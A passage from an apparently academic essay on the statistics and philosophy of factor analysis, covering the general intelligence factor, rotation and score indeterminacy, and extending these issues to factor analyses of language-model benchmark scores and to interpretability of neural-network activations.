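Visual matching, a speed test, loaded .70 on the general factor in a battery with four other speeded tests and .45 in a battery with no others. When an analyst extracts only one factor, an ability that several tests share becomes part of the general factor. Horn's criticism is correct for batteries like these.

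Floyd and colleagues summarised their results with a dependability coefficient, the share of the variance in loadings that comes from lasting differences between the inserted tests. It was .99 for 30 overlapping batteries when they excluded principal components, which gave higher loadings than the factor methods. But the formula divides each source of error by its number of conditions, so .99 describes loadings averaged over 30 batteries, three sizes and two methods. For a single analysis, the share without this division was 71 per cent. The corresponding share for the five separate batteries, also without principal components, was 42 per cent.

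The coefficient also depends on which tests the researcher inserts. Major (2010), in *The dependability of the general factor of intelligence*, repeated the analysis with 42 more varied tests and obtained .93 for separate batteries. When he removed one test of visual memory, whose loadings were much lower than the others', the coefficient fell to .82, although the remaining loadings were no less stable.

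Major then computed people's scores on the first component of each small battery and correlated them with g scores from a hierarchical model of the whole collection. The average correlation was .93 for batteries of eight tests, .89 for four and .81 for two, not counting the inserted test. These correlations are somewhat inflated because the tests in each small battery also contributed to the g scores. Even so, scores from the smallest batteries shared only about 65 per cent of their variance with the g scores. Taking the first unrotated component as g is common in practice. Major cites a survey of articles from 1994 to 2006 in which 27 of 55 exploratory analyses did so.

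### Correlating the general factors themselves

Wendy Johnson, a psychologist then at the University of Minnesota, led the best-known comparison of modelled factors. Johnson, Bouchard and colleagues (2004), in *Just one g*, analysed the scores of 436 adults aged 18 to 79, mostly twins who had grown up apart and their spouses. Over a week of assessments, they took three batteries with 42 tests in all:

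- The Comprehensive Ability Battery supplied 14 short tests, with an emphasis on inductive reasoning and verbal knowledge.
- The Hawaii Battery, with additions such as Raven's matrices (a test of completing patterns), supplied 17, with an emphasis on nonverbal reasoning and visualising patterns.
- The Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale, a widely used IQ test, supplied 11, most of which ask people to produce an answer instead of choosing one.

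For each battery, the researchers fitted three or five correlated factors with a second-order g above them. This hierarchy gives some protection against the problem with visual matching, because several speeded tests can form their own speed factor. The three g factors correlated .99, .99 and 1.00. Replacing them with a single g did not significantly worsen the fit.

In *Still just 1 g* (2008), Johnson, Jan te Nijenhuis and Thomas Bouchard repeated the test with a very different sample and very different batteries. The participants were 500 Dutch seamen of similar age and with a somewhat restricted range of ability. Their five batteries included many tests of perception and dexterity and few verbal ones. The general factors from four of the batteries correlated at least .95 with one another. The general factor from the fifth, the Cattell Culture Fair Test, correlated as little as .77 with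 the others.

The Cattell test consists of four similar pattern-reasoning tasks, so the researchers could fit only one factor to it. Example B shows why such a factor can differ from g. A researcher who gave only the three verbal tests would find one factor with loadings of .81 and might call it general ability. In the hierarchical solution, this factor is verbal ability, which correlates .71 with g. Another researcher who gave only the spatial tests would find a factor that correlated only .51 with the verbal factor.

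Results for children are more mixed. In *Are the General Factors From Different Child and Adolescent Intelligence Tests the Same?*, Floyd, Reynolds and colleagues (2013) compared pairs of widely used tests in five samples. They predicted that every correlation between the tests' general factors would be above .95. The last column of the table gives the probability of a difference from 1 at least as large as the one observed if the true correlation were 1.

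| Tests compared | Children | Correlation between g factors | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Differential Ability Scales II and Wechsler IV | 200 | .97 | .049 |
| Wechsler III and Woodcock–Johnson III | 150 | .95 | .064 |
| Differential Ability Scales and Woodcock–Johnson III | 135 | 1.00 | .89 |
| Kaufman II and Wechsler III | 116 | .89 | below .001 |
| Kaufman II and Woodcock–Johnson III | 83 | .92 | below .001 |

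Both clear exceptions involve the Kaufman test, and many of the same children were in both samples, so the exceptions may have a single explanation. A correlation of .89 leaves 21 per cent of each factor's variance unshared. Floyd and colleagues still concluded that the tests measure the same g. That conclusion is reasonable for a school psychologist choosing between the tests, but the general factors in these two pairs are very similar rather than identical.

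General factors from broad batteries do not always correlate near 1. Kaufman (2012) compared g from cognitive tests with g from tests of academic achievement. The two correlated .83 on average, ranging from .77 to .94 and generally rising with age. By contrast, *The computerized neurocognitive battery* reports that g from the Wechsler test completely captured the common factor of a set of computerised tests. Kaufman's result shows that the method can detect a difference between two general factors, which makes the correlations near 1 more informative.

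### What a correlation near 1 establishes

If two batteries share narrower abilities, a model that omits this overlap can estimate the correlation between their general factors, φ, as 1 when it is actually lower. Suppose that two batteries have the structure of Example B, with the same verbal and spatial group factors, but that their general factors correlate only .70. A verbal test in one battery then correlates .55 with a verbal test in the other and .23 with a spatial test. If the model links the batteries only through their general factors, and each test's general loading is .57, it implies the same correlation, .33φ, for both pairs of tests. Matching their average of .39 would require φ to be 1.18, so the estimate is 1, the highest possible value. If the model also lets the matching group factors correlate, the .23 correlation alone determines φ, which is .23/.33 = .70.

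Floyd and colleagues allowed for this overlap in 2013 by letting matching abilities correlate across tests. Johnson and colleagues had allowed some individual tests to correlate across batteries, in areas such as number, memory span and word knowledge, and reported that loosening the model further did not lower the correlations between the g factors. They also tried a model with no narrower factors. It fitted much worse, but its three g factors were again completely correlated, so a correlation of 1 does not by itself show that the model is right.

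With the overlap properly modelled, a value near 1 means that one common factor can account for the general part of both batteries. Such a value is strong evidence that g is not an arbitrary average that changes with every choice of tests, at least for batteries of the usual breadth. But the evidence comes mostly from conventional tests. In the 2004 study, the researchers omitted a test of aesthetic judgement as irrelevant to cognitive ability, and left out others, including tests of originality, drawing and social perception, to save time and avoid duplication. Batteries may yield the same general factor because the psychologists who build them broadly agree about what counts as a mental test.

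A high correlation between the g factors of different batteries also does not determine anyone's score. In the Wechsler part of the 2004 study, the three first-order factors loaded about .88, .82 and .78 on g. Even if we knew everyone's exact score on all three factors, ρ² would be .88, and two researchers who each had only those scores could construct versions of g that correlated as low as .75 with each other. Yet the estimated correlation between the g of this battery and the g of each of the other two is .99 or more. That estimate applies to variables that fit all the batteries at once. Adding batteries narrows the choice of such variables but still leaves more than one.

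The result is also compatible with several causes. In Thomson's theory, the total of all the bonds is the common factor of any battery drawn at random from the same pool, so two such batteries would yield the same g. Abilities that help one another equally would also produce this result. If eight abilities all correlate .27 because of mutualism, and a researcher splits them into two batteries of four, the correlations between the batteries are as high as those within them, so φ is 1.

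### Language models as test-takers

Researchers have applied the same methods to language models, AI systems trained to predict and produce text. They analyze models' scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems, in place of people's scores on tests.

Early studies of language models disagreed about the number of factors. Ryan Burnell and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, applied factor analysis to 29 models and 27 tasks. They found three factors, which they called reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. In the same year, David Ilić analysed 1,232 models from a public leaderboard and reported a single factor that explained 85 per cent of the variance. In 2024, Ilić and Gilles Gignac analysed 591 models on 12 tests. They found that all the tests correlated positively, and they identified a general factor and a narrower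 factor for knowledge, reading and writing. Larger models tended to score higher on the general factor, with diminishing returns. Finding three factors may be compatible with finding one general factor, as it was for Thurstone's data, if the three factors correlate.

Other researchers have used principal components, which need no rule for placing the axes because each component accounts for as much of the remaining variance as possible. In *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), Yangjun Ruan, Chris Maddison and Tatsunori Hashimoto applied this method to the scores of dozens of openly available models on common benchmarks. The first component explained about 80 per cent of the variance, and the first three about 97 per cent. These percentages are not comparable with those from factor analysis, because components also include unique variance.

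In November 2025 Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, ran a principal component analysis on the group's collection of benchmark results. The first component was general capability. The second separated models that were good at agentic tasks, which involve many steps with software tools, from models that were good at mathematics and interpreting images. Anthropic's Claude models scored high on the second component, so Burnham called it "Claudiness".

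This solution has the same form as the general-and-contrast solution of Example B, so an analyst could rotate it in the same way. The rotation would replace general capability and Claudiness with two new dimensions, perhaps one for agentic work and one for mathematics and images, that describe the scores just as well. Claudiness is linked with one developer, which suggests that it partly reflects how companies choose to train their models. If those choices changed, the dimension could disappear from the next set of models.

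The general dimension in language models' benchmark scores is harder to interpret than g in people, because language models have improved quickly on almost everything at once. Suppose that each of 20 benchmarks correlates .77 with a model's release date, and that the benchmarks are uncorrelated among models released at the same time. Any two benchmarks then correlate .77² = .59. One factor fits perfectly, with a ρ² of .97, and that factor is the release date. If a researcher divided the benchmarks into two batteries, their general factors would correlate 1.

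Psychologists avoid the equivalent mistake with people by adjusting for age. A battery given to children from 5 to 15 would produce a very large general factor if the analyst ignored their ages, because older children do better at everything. Johnson and colleagues corrected all 42 tests for age and sex before their analysis. The corresponding step for language models is to hold release date constant. If two benchmarks correlate .60 overall and each correlates .70 with release date, their correlation among models released on the same date is (.60 − .49)/(1 − .49) = .22.

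Language models are also related to one another. Developers often make new models by further training existing ones, so hundreds of entries on a public leaderboard may descend from a few originals. The 2004 study had a milder form of this problem because its sample included twins. Its authors expected this to make the model appear to fit better than it did, but to have little effect on the estimates. The effect can be much larger with language models. If 500 models were near copies of 10 originals, the correlations would rest on little more than 10 independent cases, and two unrelated benchmarks could easily correlate .3 or more by chance.

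Researchers have an advantage over psychologists here because they often know how a model was made. Ruan and colleagues found that within a family of models, scores on the main components rise steadily with the logarithm of the computing power used in training. Computing power is thus a plausible common cause that investigators can measure without benchmarks and developers can change deliberately. But it is a cause of differences between models and need not correspond to any single ability inside one, since more training could improve many separate skills together. To find out whether the skills are connected, researchers could train a model further on one kind of problem, such as mathematics, and measure how much its scores on unrelated benchmarks change.

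## Whether a factor is a real attribute or a summary

Psychologists who accept that broad test batteries yield nearly the same g can still disagree about whether g exists. Realists hold that a factor is an attribute that people have whether or not anyone tests them, and that it causes their test scores. Instrumentalists hold that it is a useful summary of the scores. The argument is almost as old as factor analysis and can still be heated. The Replication Index blog post *Attack on the Pseudometricians* (2024) defends latent variables (unobserved variables such as factors) after the psychologist William Revelle compared them to the Easter bunny.

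### What the early factor analysts believed

According to *Looking back* (Lovie and Lovie, 2011), Spearman regarded intelligence as a general property of the mind that psychologists can know only indirectly. He assumed this structure in advance and defended it all his life. One principle of his theory of cognition was that each mind has a limited amount of mental energy, which a person can partly direct at will. He later guessed that g was energy of this kind, which would explain why a single quantity affects every test. A realist like Spearman can treat score indeterminacy as ignorance of how much energy each person has, and with one factor there are no axes to rotate. But it matters to him which causal model is right, because Thomson's bonds would produce the same correlations without any general energy.

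Thurstone also thought that factors could be real abilities, but he separated counting them from identifying them. In his 1931 paper *Multiple Factor Analysis*, he imagined a table of correlations among motor tests that took three independent abilities to explain. The next task, he wrote, would be to "hunt about" for their nature. Rotation is a bigger problem for his position than for Spearman's. If verbal and spatial ability are the real causes, a 45° mixture of them is not, so Thurstone needed a reason to think that simple structure finds the right axes.

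The British psychologist Cyril Burt saw factors as principles of classification. According to a contemporary review of his book *The Factors of the Mind*, he held that psychologists use factors as other scientists use rectangular co-ordinates, because a simplified description helps them organise their facts. Whether a factor also has psychological significance depends on choosing traits and people properly. The reviewer agreed that treating factors as causal abilities was outdated, but doubted that co-ordinates could measure creative mental activity.

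Burt compared factors to the grid on a map, which a surveyor can turn without moving any towns. On this view, rotation is harmless and it doesn't matter what caused the test scores. Score indeterminacy fits the comparison less well, because a grid gives every town one position, whereas the factor model does not give every person a single factor score. The comparison therefore suits components better than common factors.

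Thomson described factors as "fictitious" tests. Psychologists could have chosen one real test from each group of similar tests and kept it as a fixed standard, much as they kept the Binet intelligence scale, which only a few recognised experts were allowed to alter. But real tests measure mixtures of things. A factor is an imaginary pure test, which an analyst approximates by weighting real tests so that their unwanted parts tend to cancel. In his textbook, Thomson warned against "reifying" factors, or mistaking them for things. Tredoux notes that Thomson accepted factor analysis as a method of description and doubted only the causal claims that psychologists based on it. But Thomson's own picture of the mind as an intricate network of influences was also a claim about reality, and psychologists cannot confirm it from the correlations either.

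Gould made the same warning famous, mainly by arguing that g can disappear when an analyst rotates the axes. The philosopher Kent Johnson points out that Gould focused on principal components, which have no score indeterminacy. Gould therefore left out the objection from score indeterminacy, which applies even to Spearman's single factor.

### Intervening variables and hypothetical constructs

Psychologists who studied learning in the 1940s had a similar argument about unobserved quantities such as drive and habit strength. MacCorquodale and Meehl (1948), in *On a Distinction Between Hypothetical Constructs and Intervening Variables*, proposed sorting these quantities into two kinds. An intervening variable is shorthand for a relation between observable things. For example, the electrical resistance of a wire means only that a certain voltage will produce a certain current. A hypothetical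 construct, such as the electron, is supposed to exist, and statements about it mean more than the observations that support them.

The difference between an intervening variable and a hypothetical construct affects what could prove a claim wrong. Statements about an intervening variable are true whenever the observed laws hold, but a hypothetical construct can be false even then. The theory that a gas consists of small colliding particles implies that its pressure times its volume is constant at a fixed temperature, but that law does not imply that the particles exist. MacCorquodale and Meehl borrowed the term "surplus meaning" for what such a theory adds to the observations.

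The psychologist Clark Hull defined habit strength as a product of four measurable influences, including the number of rewards and the delay before each one. A theorist could group these influences in 15 ways and name each group without changing any prediction. This freedom resembles the freedom to rotate factors. The choice of grouping doesn't matter if the names are only shorthand, but if a theorist claims that habit strength is a state of the nervous system, some groupings may be right and others wrong.

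The regression score is an intervening variable, because anyone can calculate it from the test scores. A loading, apart from its sign, is also an intervening variable, because an analyst can calculate it from the observed correlations. Mental energy is clearly a hypothetical construct.

The common factor does not fit easily into either class. Even without a psychological interpretation, it cannot be a summary of the test scores, because they do not determine 26 per cent of its variance in Example A. An instrumentalist who wants to posit nothing beyond the observations can use only loadings and weighted sums of the scores.

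### Whether the model needs a real cause

*The Theoretical Status of Latent Variables* (Borsboom, Mellenbergh and van Heerden, 2003) defends realism, the view that a factor is a real attribute, by arguing that researchers already assume it when they use the model. When they call a weighted sum of test scores an estimate of the factor, they assume that the symbol in the equation stands for something real.

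Borsboom and colleagues first argue that using a reflective model, as factor analysis does, makes sense only if the factor exists independently of the tests. In a reflective model, the latent variable produces the observed ones. For example, a person's dominance exists before they answer the item "I would make a good military leader" and makes them more likely to agree with it. In a formative model, the observed variables make up the latent one. Socioeconomic status is a summary of income, education and neighbourhood, so a pay rise increases a person's status rather than resulting from it.

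They also reject the view that a factor is just the procedure used to measure it. On that view, tests 1 and 2 would measure one factor, and tests 2 and 3 would measure another. A psychologist could not ask whether all three tests measure the same thing, or compare the general factors of different batteries.

Their third argument is about error. Suppose that John has a higher estimated score than Jane, and a psychologist concludes that he is more intelligent. The model allows for this conclusion to be mistaken, which is possible only if there is a true order of their intelligence.

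When a psychologist talks about error in a score, there must be some fact the score can be wrong about, but that fact doesn't have to be a hidden cause. If John's score is meant to indicate how many of the 8,100 two-digit addition problems he could solve, it can be wrong even if no single ability produces his answers. An instrumentalist can also be wrong about how John and Jane will do on the next test.

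Borsboom and colleagues expect some opponents to replace truth with fit. They answer that two models with the same correlations would then be equally true, even if one had a single factor and the other had two. In Example B, the factors correlate .51 in one solution and zero in another, and both solutions fit perfectly. A realist has to say that at most one of these correlations describes the real causes. An instrumentalist can answer that the correlation depends on the description, just as how far one town lies east of another depends on which way the map's grid points.

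The paper does not claim that a good fit proves that a factor exists. It cites a 1978 demonstration by R. Wood, who treated the results of coin tosses as answers to test questions. The tosses perfectly fitted the Rasch model, in which the chance of a correct answer depends on a person's ability and the question's difficulty, even though nobody is better than anyone else at getting heads.

A realist can accept score indeterminacy, provided that a real cause determines which version of the factor is correct. Indeterminacy in the choice of axes and causal model is harder to accept, because a realist has to hold that one set of axes and one causal model are right, and needs evidence from outside the correlations to find them.

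### Differences between people and processes within a person

Borsboom and colleagues are realists about factors, but they add a restriction that many users of factor analysis overlook. The usual data come from testing many people once, so the factor explains differences between people. This does not imply that the factor operates within each person.

Their example is the claim that Einstein could not have discovered E = mc² without his extraordinary intelligence. If a test asked Einstein for the next number after 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, he would read the numbers, hold them in memory, try out some rules, notice that each number is the sum of the previous two, and write 13. These steps involve perception, memory and insight, but none of them is general intelligence. Saying that Einstein would have scored lower with John's intelligence only restates the difference between Einstein and John.

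Changing one person's height has the same effect as choosing a person of a different height. For example, platform shoes would let someone reach a higher shelf, and a taller person could reach it too. Nobody has shown that changing one person's intelligence has the same effect as choosing a person of different intelligence.

The structure of the differences between people can be unlike the structure of the variation within each person. Suppose everyone in Example A took the four tests every day for a year, and each person's scores varied only through unrelated random errors. One person's 365 sets of scores would show almost no correlations and no factor. People's average scores on the four tests would still correlate across people, and a factor analysis of those averages would find the usual factor. In simulations by Peter Molenaar and colleagues, some individuals followed a one-factor model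 over time, others a two-factor model, and so on. When the researchers analysed everyone at a single moment, a model with one or two factors fitted very well, although most individuals had some other structure.

Borsboom and colleagues distinguish three kinds of latent variable. A locally homogeneous variable has the same structure within each person as between people, which might be true of moods or anxiety. A locally heterogeneous variable has different structures in different people. A locally irrelevant variable, such as a perfectly stable trait, differs between people but does not vary within any of them. Borsboom and colleagues call it slightly embarrassing that psychologists can't say which kind most of their variables are. Finding out requires repeated measurements of the same people or a detailed study of how people solve the test problems.

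Weinberger objected in 2015 that a latent variable can be a cause only if it acts within people. In *What is causal about individual differences?* (2015), Borsboom replied that the objection clarifies how strong the assumptions behind latent variable models are. The objection is somewhat persuasive, because if changing John's general ability would not change any of his scores, it is hard to see how a difference in general ability could cause the difference between his scores and Jane's.

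The Einstein example also does not rule out that general ability could affect how well each mental step works, much as Spearman's energy was supposed to. An engine's power, similarly, is not a step in the engine's cycle, but it affects how the car performs on every road. Borsboom and colleagues allow for this possibility, but they argue that data on differences between people cannot establish it, however many times researchers replicate the result.

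Realism restricted to differences between people is compatible with more causal indeterminacy than Spearman's realism. The dimension along which people differ could be real even if overlapping processes produce it and those processes vary from person to person. But the dimension would then be a feature of a population, so a psychologist couldn't use it to explain how a particular child solved a problem.

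### Whether prediction needs a factor

If an employer wants to predict job performance from four tests, the best linear prediction is the weighted sum of the scores that correlates most highly with performance. A factor score estimate is also a weighted sum of those scores, so at best it predicts performance equally well. This weakens a possible instrumentalist defense of factors as tools for prediction.

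Take the earlier example in which performance correlates .40, .30, .25 and .20 with the tests of Example A. These figures are half the loadings, so the best weights are half those of the regression score. Both sums explain 19 per cent of the variance in performance. Now suppose that the fourth test calls for a skill that the job also requires, and correlates .40 with performance instead of .20:

| | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Variance in performance explained |
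|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights for estimating the factor | .58 | .24 | .17 | .12 | 21% |
| Best weights for predicting performance | .23 | .10 | .07 | .29 | 26% |

The fourth test now matters most to the employer, although it is the worst measure of the factor.

The factor model can still help when data are scarce. Suppose that the original correlations hold, that the loadings are known from a large study, and that the employer has performance ratings for only 50 workers. Four weights estimated separately from so few people would contain a lot of chance error. By a rough calculation, they would explain about 11 per cent of the variance in performance among new workers, while using the factor weights and estimating only one slope would explain about 17 per cent. But this gain comes from knowing the proportions of the weights, which depend only on the loadings, so it doesn't require anyone's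 true factor score and would be the same whichever version of the factor was real.

Johnson points out that the part of a factor that the test scores don't determine adds nothing to predictions made from those scores. Someone who cared only about prediction could use factor analysis to find the weights and then ignore the factor. He thinks this practice is common but somewhat inconsistent. He also rejects Gould's description of factor analysis as "brutally empirical", because a strict empiricist would keep only the estimate of the factor.

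Borsboom and colleagues object that an instrumentalist has no principled reason to prefer one set of weights to another. This is too strong when there is an outside variable to predict, because an employer can choose the weights that predict it best. The objection is more convincing when there is no such variable. The regression score's weights are best for estimating the factor, but that is no reason to use them if there is no factor to estimate. An instrumentalist would need another aim, such as accounting for as much of the tests' variance as possible, and would end up with a component.

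Rotation and the rival causal models aren't a problem for instrumentalism, because it makes no claim about causes. It avoids score indeterminacy only by replacing the factor with a weighted sum of the test scores. It also doesn't explain why the predictions succeed, and an employer who doesn't know why the weights work can't tell whether they will still work after the job changes.

### Underdetermination in exact form

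Philosophers often discuss whether two theories could fit all possible evidence equally well, but they have few worked examples. Johnson offers score indeterminacy as one. It is unusually precise because we can replace one version of the factor with another without changing the number of factors, the loadings, any mean or standard deviation, or any correlation among the tests, factors and unique parts. By contrast, rotation changes the loadings, and replacing g with Thomson's bonds changes nearly everything except the test scores.

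The philosopher John Norton has argued that when two theories differ only in parts that don't affect what we observe, we should treat those parts as representing nothing. Physicists did this with the ether, the medium once thought to carry light. No observation could identify the ether's state of rest, so they concluded that there was no such state. By the same reasoning, a psychologist should discard the part of the factor that the tests don't determine.

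Johnson replies that discarding this part means giving up the model, because the estimate that remains isn't a factor. Removing the ether's state of rest left the successful predictions and the rest of the physical theory in place. The same move in factor analysis would remove the common cause that the theory was supposed to provide, which an instrumentalist might accept but a realist could not.

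A larger sample doesn't remove factor indeterminacy. Adding a new test can reduce it, but may also change what the tests measure. Suppose people imagine objects rotating in four tests, and in a fifth they work out which way they are facing after an imaginary walk around a town. The five tests may measure the ability to rotate images or a broader spatial ability. Johnson suspects that in some cases there may be no fact about which they measure. A realist who expects separate brain mechanisms for the two tasks would disagree and look for evidence of them.

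He separates four kinds of uncertainty:

- Noise from outside the quantity of interest, including sampling error.
- A random part of the quantity itself, whose distribution we know. If we know that the factor in Example A is a particular normally distributed variable, someone's score is still uncertain by a standard deviation of .51.
- A random part whose distribution we don't know. The factor might be symmetrical, skewed or divided into two peaks.
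- A random part whose distribution is unknown and may also differ between groups or over time.

The last kind can undermine a comparison of two schools. Test scores and loadings could be the same in both schools while the factor is distributed differently in each. A researcher would conclude that the schools do not differ, and no analysis of these tests could reveal the mistake.

According to Johnson, researchers and their software usually treat all this uncertainty as if it were the first kind. They calculate one estimate for each person and continue with their analysis. He thinks they do this partly because the last two kinds are hard to handle. A Bayesian would need a prior distribution over almost every possible distribution, and there is no neutral way to choose one.

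Johnson tentatively makes three recommendations. Researchers should consider how the shapes of the possible factors differ, as well as the minimum correlation, because a factor that people either have or lack means something different from one with a skewed distribution. They should use Chebyshev's inequality, whose limits stay the same even if the distribution changes from group to group, since the variance does not change. They should also add this uncertainty to that from other sources. If sampling error contributed a variance of .05 to a score in Example A, the total would be .26 + .05 = .31, and the 95 per cent limits would widen from 2.3 to 2.5 on either side of the estimate. Johnson admits that probability theory alone does not justify this simple addition when the distribution is unknown.

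These recommendations apply to a realist who accepts the factor model and its axes. Following them would mean reporting scores more honestly, but the wider limits are still calculated on the assumption that a common factor exists. They don't allow for the possibility that bonds or mutualism produced the correlations.

### Maraun's picture and Peeters's pragmatism

Maraun regards the unobservable cause as an interpretation that psychologists have added to the model's equations. In *Myths and confusions*, he calls the standard view of latent variable models the "Central Account" and titles the second part "The Central Account is Mythology".

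The factor made with a coin supports him. Suppose the researcher tosses the coin for each person a week after the tests. Everyone can see the result, so the factor is fully observable. It can't have caused the test scores, because part of it did not exist when people took the tests. Yet it satisfies every equation in the model, so the mathematics doesn't require a factor to be unobservable or to cause the test scores.

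*Latent variable theory* (2008) keeps a realist view of latent variables but makes them less mysterious by distinguishing them from observed variables only by what we can know. On this account, a variable is observed if we can infer it from the data with certainty, and latent if the inference could be wrong. The coin factor would then be observed for anyone with a record of the tosses and latent for everyone else. But this does not settle which of the many possible variables a psychologist is trying to infer.

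Realists can agree with Maraun that they are adding a cause to the equations. Physicists likewise added particles to the gas law, and they were right to, but they had other evidence for particles. MacCorquodale and Meehl's distinction is a reminder that psychologists need other evidence for g too. Score indeterminacy is no problem for Maraun's own view, since he accepts every set of scores that satisfies the equations as a factor. But his view can't explain why the tests correlate, or why batteries built by different publishers yield such similar general factors.

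Peeters tries to resolve the question by appealing to the size of the data. His theorem describes a limit in which all versions of a factor converge, so a realist and an instrumentalist would give everyone the same score. He proposes a "pragmatist-realist" position, which he sums up as "if it works, it works". On this view, successfully recovering a factor justifies believing in it, as long as the model adequately describes how the data arose.

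Peeters does not think it matters whether anyone can name the factor, and he warns against assuming that a name explains something or shows that it exists. In his geometrical view, measurements of a thousand variables may all lie close to a flat surface with only a few dimensions, and that surface can be real even if no ordinary word describes it. This view suits satellite images better than psychology, where researchers usually want to know what they have measured.

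Pragmatic realism deals well with score indeterminacy when there are enough variables, but it doesn't settle the choice of axes. With an unlimited number of verbal and spatial tests like those in Example B, an analyst could recover everyone's scores on the verbal and spatial factors or, equally well, on the general and contrast factors. Both descriptions would work because they describe the same surface, so their success is a reason to believe in the surface but not in either pair of factors.

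Peeters requires that the model describe how the data arose, which is also harder to check than whether the model works. If Thomson was right, a very large battery of tests would recover the total of each person's bonds almost exactly. The scores would be stable, new tests would keep fitting the model, and its predictions would succeed. That would justify believing in a real quantity, but the quantity would be a sum of many separate influences rather than a single ability.

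## The same problems in reading latent variables from neural networks

A neural network passes its input through a series of layers, each of which turns one list of numbers into another by taking weighted sums and usually applying a simple nonlinear function. The numbers a layer produces for an input are its activations. Interpretability researchers, who study how networks work internally, look for meaningful variables behind these numbers, such as whether a sentence is about chemistry. Their data resemble a psychologist's, with inputs in place of people and neurons (the positions in the list) in place of tests. Like psychologists, they have to choose axes and decide how much of each variable an input contains, but they can run experiments on a network that psychologists can't run on a person.

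### Rotating a hidden layer

Suppose that a layer computes activations h = Wx from its input x, without any nonlinear function, and that the next layer computes Vh. Take any square matrix M with an inverse, and replace W with MW and V with VM⁻¹:

(VM⁻¹)(MW)x = VWx

The activations are now Mh instead of h, but every input still gives the same output. The same cancellation lets an analyst replace one set of oblique factors with another. A researcher interpreting single neurons could find different meanings in the two networks, although they compute the same function.

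A nonlinear function removes most of this freedom. ReLU, the most common simple one, acts on each neuron separately and replaces negative numbers with zero. It turns (−1, 1) into (0, 1) and (−1, −1) into (0, 0), so the two cases are still different when they reach the next layer. If we first rotate the axes by 45°, the two pairs become (−1.41, 0) and (0, −1.41), and ReLU turns both into (0, 0), so no later layer can recover the difference.

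Reordering the neurons is still harmless, and so is multiplying a neuron by a positive number α, because ReLU(αz) = α ReLU(z) and the next layer can divide by α. *On the Symmetries of Deep Learning Models and their Internal Representations* (Godfrey, Brown and colleagues, 2022) proves that these are the only invertible linear changes before ReLU that a linear change after it can undo. The S-shaped sigmoid function allows only reordering. Some networks can have more freedom. For example, *Hidden symmetries of ReLU networks* (2023) shows that if a layer's activations all lie in a flat subspace, different weights in the next layer can have the same effect.

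Godfrey and colleagues also tested the difference on a small image classifier. They changed the activations of one layer, froze the network up to that point and retrained the later layers. A random rotation reduced accuracy much more than a random reordering and rescaling did. In a larger classifier, rotating the axes of a layer with ReLU left fewer neurons with a recognisable meaning, but it had no such effect in versions without a nonlinear function at that point. Researchers therefore have a reason to start with the individual neurons where there is a ReLU. Still, trained networks don't all have the same neurons in a different order. When the researchers joined the early layers of one network to the later layers of another, accuracy fell noticeably more if they allowed only reordering and rescaling in between than if they allowed any linear map.

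In transformers, the standard design for language models, one part can still be rotated freely. This is the residual stream, a running list of numbers that each layer reads and adds to. *SliceGPT* (2024), a paper on compressing language models, proves that rotating this stream doesn't change the output if the weights that write to it and read from it are adjusted to match. *Output-aware Residual Stream Pruning for Large Language Models* (2026) explains that the nonlinear functions inside the layers don't prevent this, because the reading weights cancel the rotation before those functions act and the writing weights restore it afterwards. Rotating a stream with 768 positions involves choosing 294,528 angles, compared with 45 for ten orthogonal factors.

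The freedom to rotate the stream depends on how the network normalises it. Dividing the list by its length doesn't restrict this freedom, because rotation preserves length. Some networks also subtract the average of the list, which singles out one direction, but *SliceGPT* shows how to convert them into networks that only divide by length. *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) describes designs in which a general rotation changes the output, because they rescale each position of a layer's output separately before adding it to the stream.

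In theory, then, the individual positions in the residual stream should have no special meaning, but in trained models they do stand out. *Privileged Bases in the Transformer Residual Stream* (Elhage, Lasenby and Olah, 2023) tentatively attributes this to the optimiser Adam, which adjusts the step size for each weight separately and so does not treat all directions alike. An experiment in *adam optimizer causes privileged basis in transformer* supports this explanation, since the preferred axes disappeared when a small model was trained with plain gradient descent. The axes can therefore carry traces of training that the network's function does not require, and such traces are not evidence that each position stands for a separate concept.

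### Recovering the causes of images

Other researchers tried to train networks whose latent variables would match the causes of the data, such as the position, size and colour of an object in a picture. They called a representation disentangled if changing one cause changed only one latent variable. They mainly used variational autoencoders. The encoder turns each input into a probability distribution over a few latent variables, and the decoder approximately reconstructs the input from values drawn from that distribution. Training also pulls the distributions towards a prior, usually one in which the latent variables are independent and normal.

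Locatello, Bauer and colleagues (2018) proved in *Challenging Common Assumptions in the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* that unsupervised disentanglement is impossible in general without further assumptions. For any set of independent latent variables with a continuous distribution, infinitely many other sets have exactly the same distribution, with each new variable depending on all the old ones. A decoder that first converts the new variables back to the old ones will generate the same data.

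Linear independent component analysis can fix the axes when the factors are not normal, but it doesn't work here because the decoder may be nonlinear. For example, we can convert two independent variables, each spread evenly between 0 and 1, to normal scores, rotate the axes by 45°, and convert the results back. The point (.84, .50) has normal scores of 1 and 0, which the rotation changes to .71 and .71, so the point moves to (.76, .76). The two new variables are also independent and spread evenly between 0 and 1. A nonlinear decoder could produce the same images from either pair, so we can't tell from the images which pair produced them.

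Locatello and colleagues also trained more than 12,000 models, using six methods on seven sets of images with 50 random seeds, which determine the random numbers that training starts with. The seeds and settings mattered more than the choice of method, and they found no reliable way to identify the well-disentangled models without labels for the true causes.

Their later summary, *A Commentary on the Unsupervised Learning of Disentangled Representations* (2020), lists the ways to solve the problem as explicit supervision, implicit supervision and assumptions built into the method. Researchers have since used all three. In 2020, Ilyes Khemakhem and colleagues proved that a variational autoencoder can recover its latent variables, apart from simple transformations, if researchers also observe something that changes the variables' distributions enough, such as a time or a class label. In the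 same year, Locatello and others used pairs of images in which only some of the causes had changed. Such assumptions serve the same purpose as a rotation rule, but a researcher who collects the images can sometimes make sure that they hold.

### Sparse autoencoders and simple structure

Researchers who study language models usually take a trained network and look for meaningful directions in its activations. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because they respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites each list of activations as a sum of a few directions chosen from a large dictionary:

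z = σ(Wh + b), h ≈ Dz + c

Here the columns of D are the directions, and z contains the strength of each one in the current input. Researchers call each direction, together with its strength, a feature. Training makes the reconstruction of h as accurate as possible while keeping most entries of z at zero. One version uses ReLU for σ and penalises the sum of the strengths, while another, TopK, keeps only the k largest strengths.

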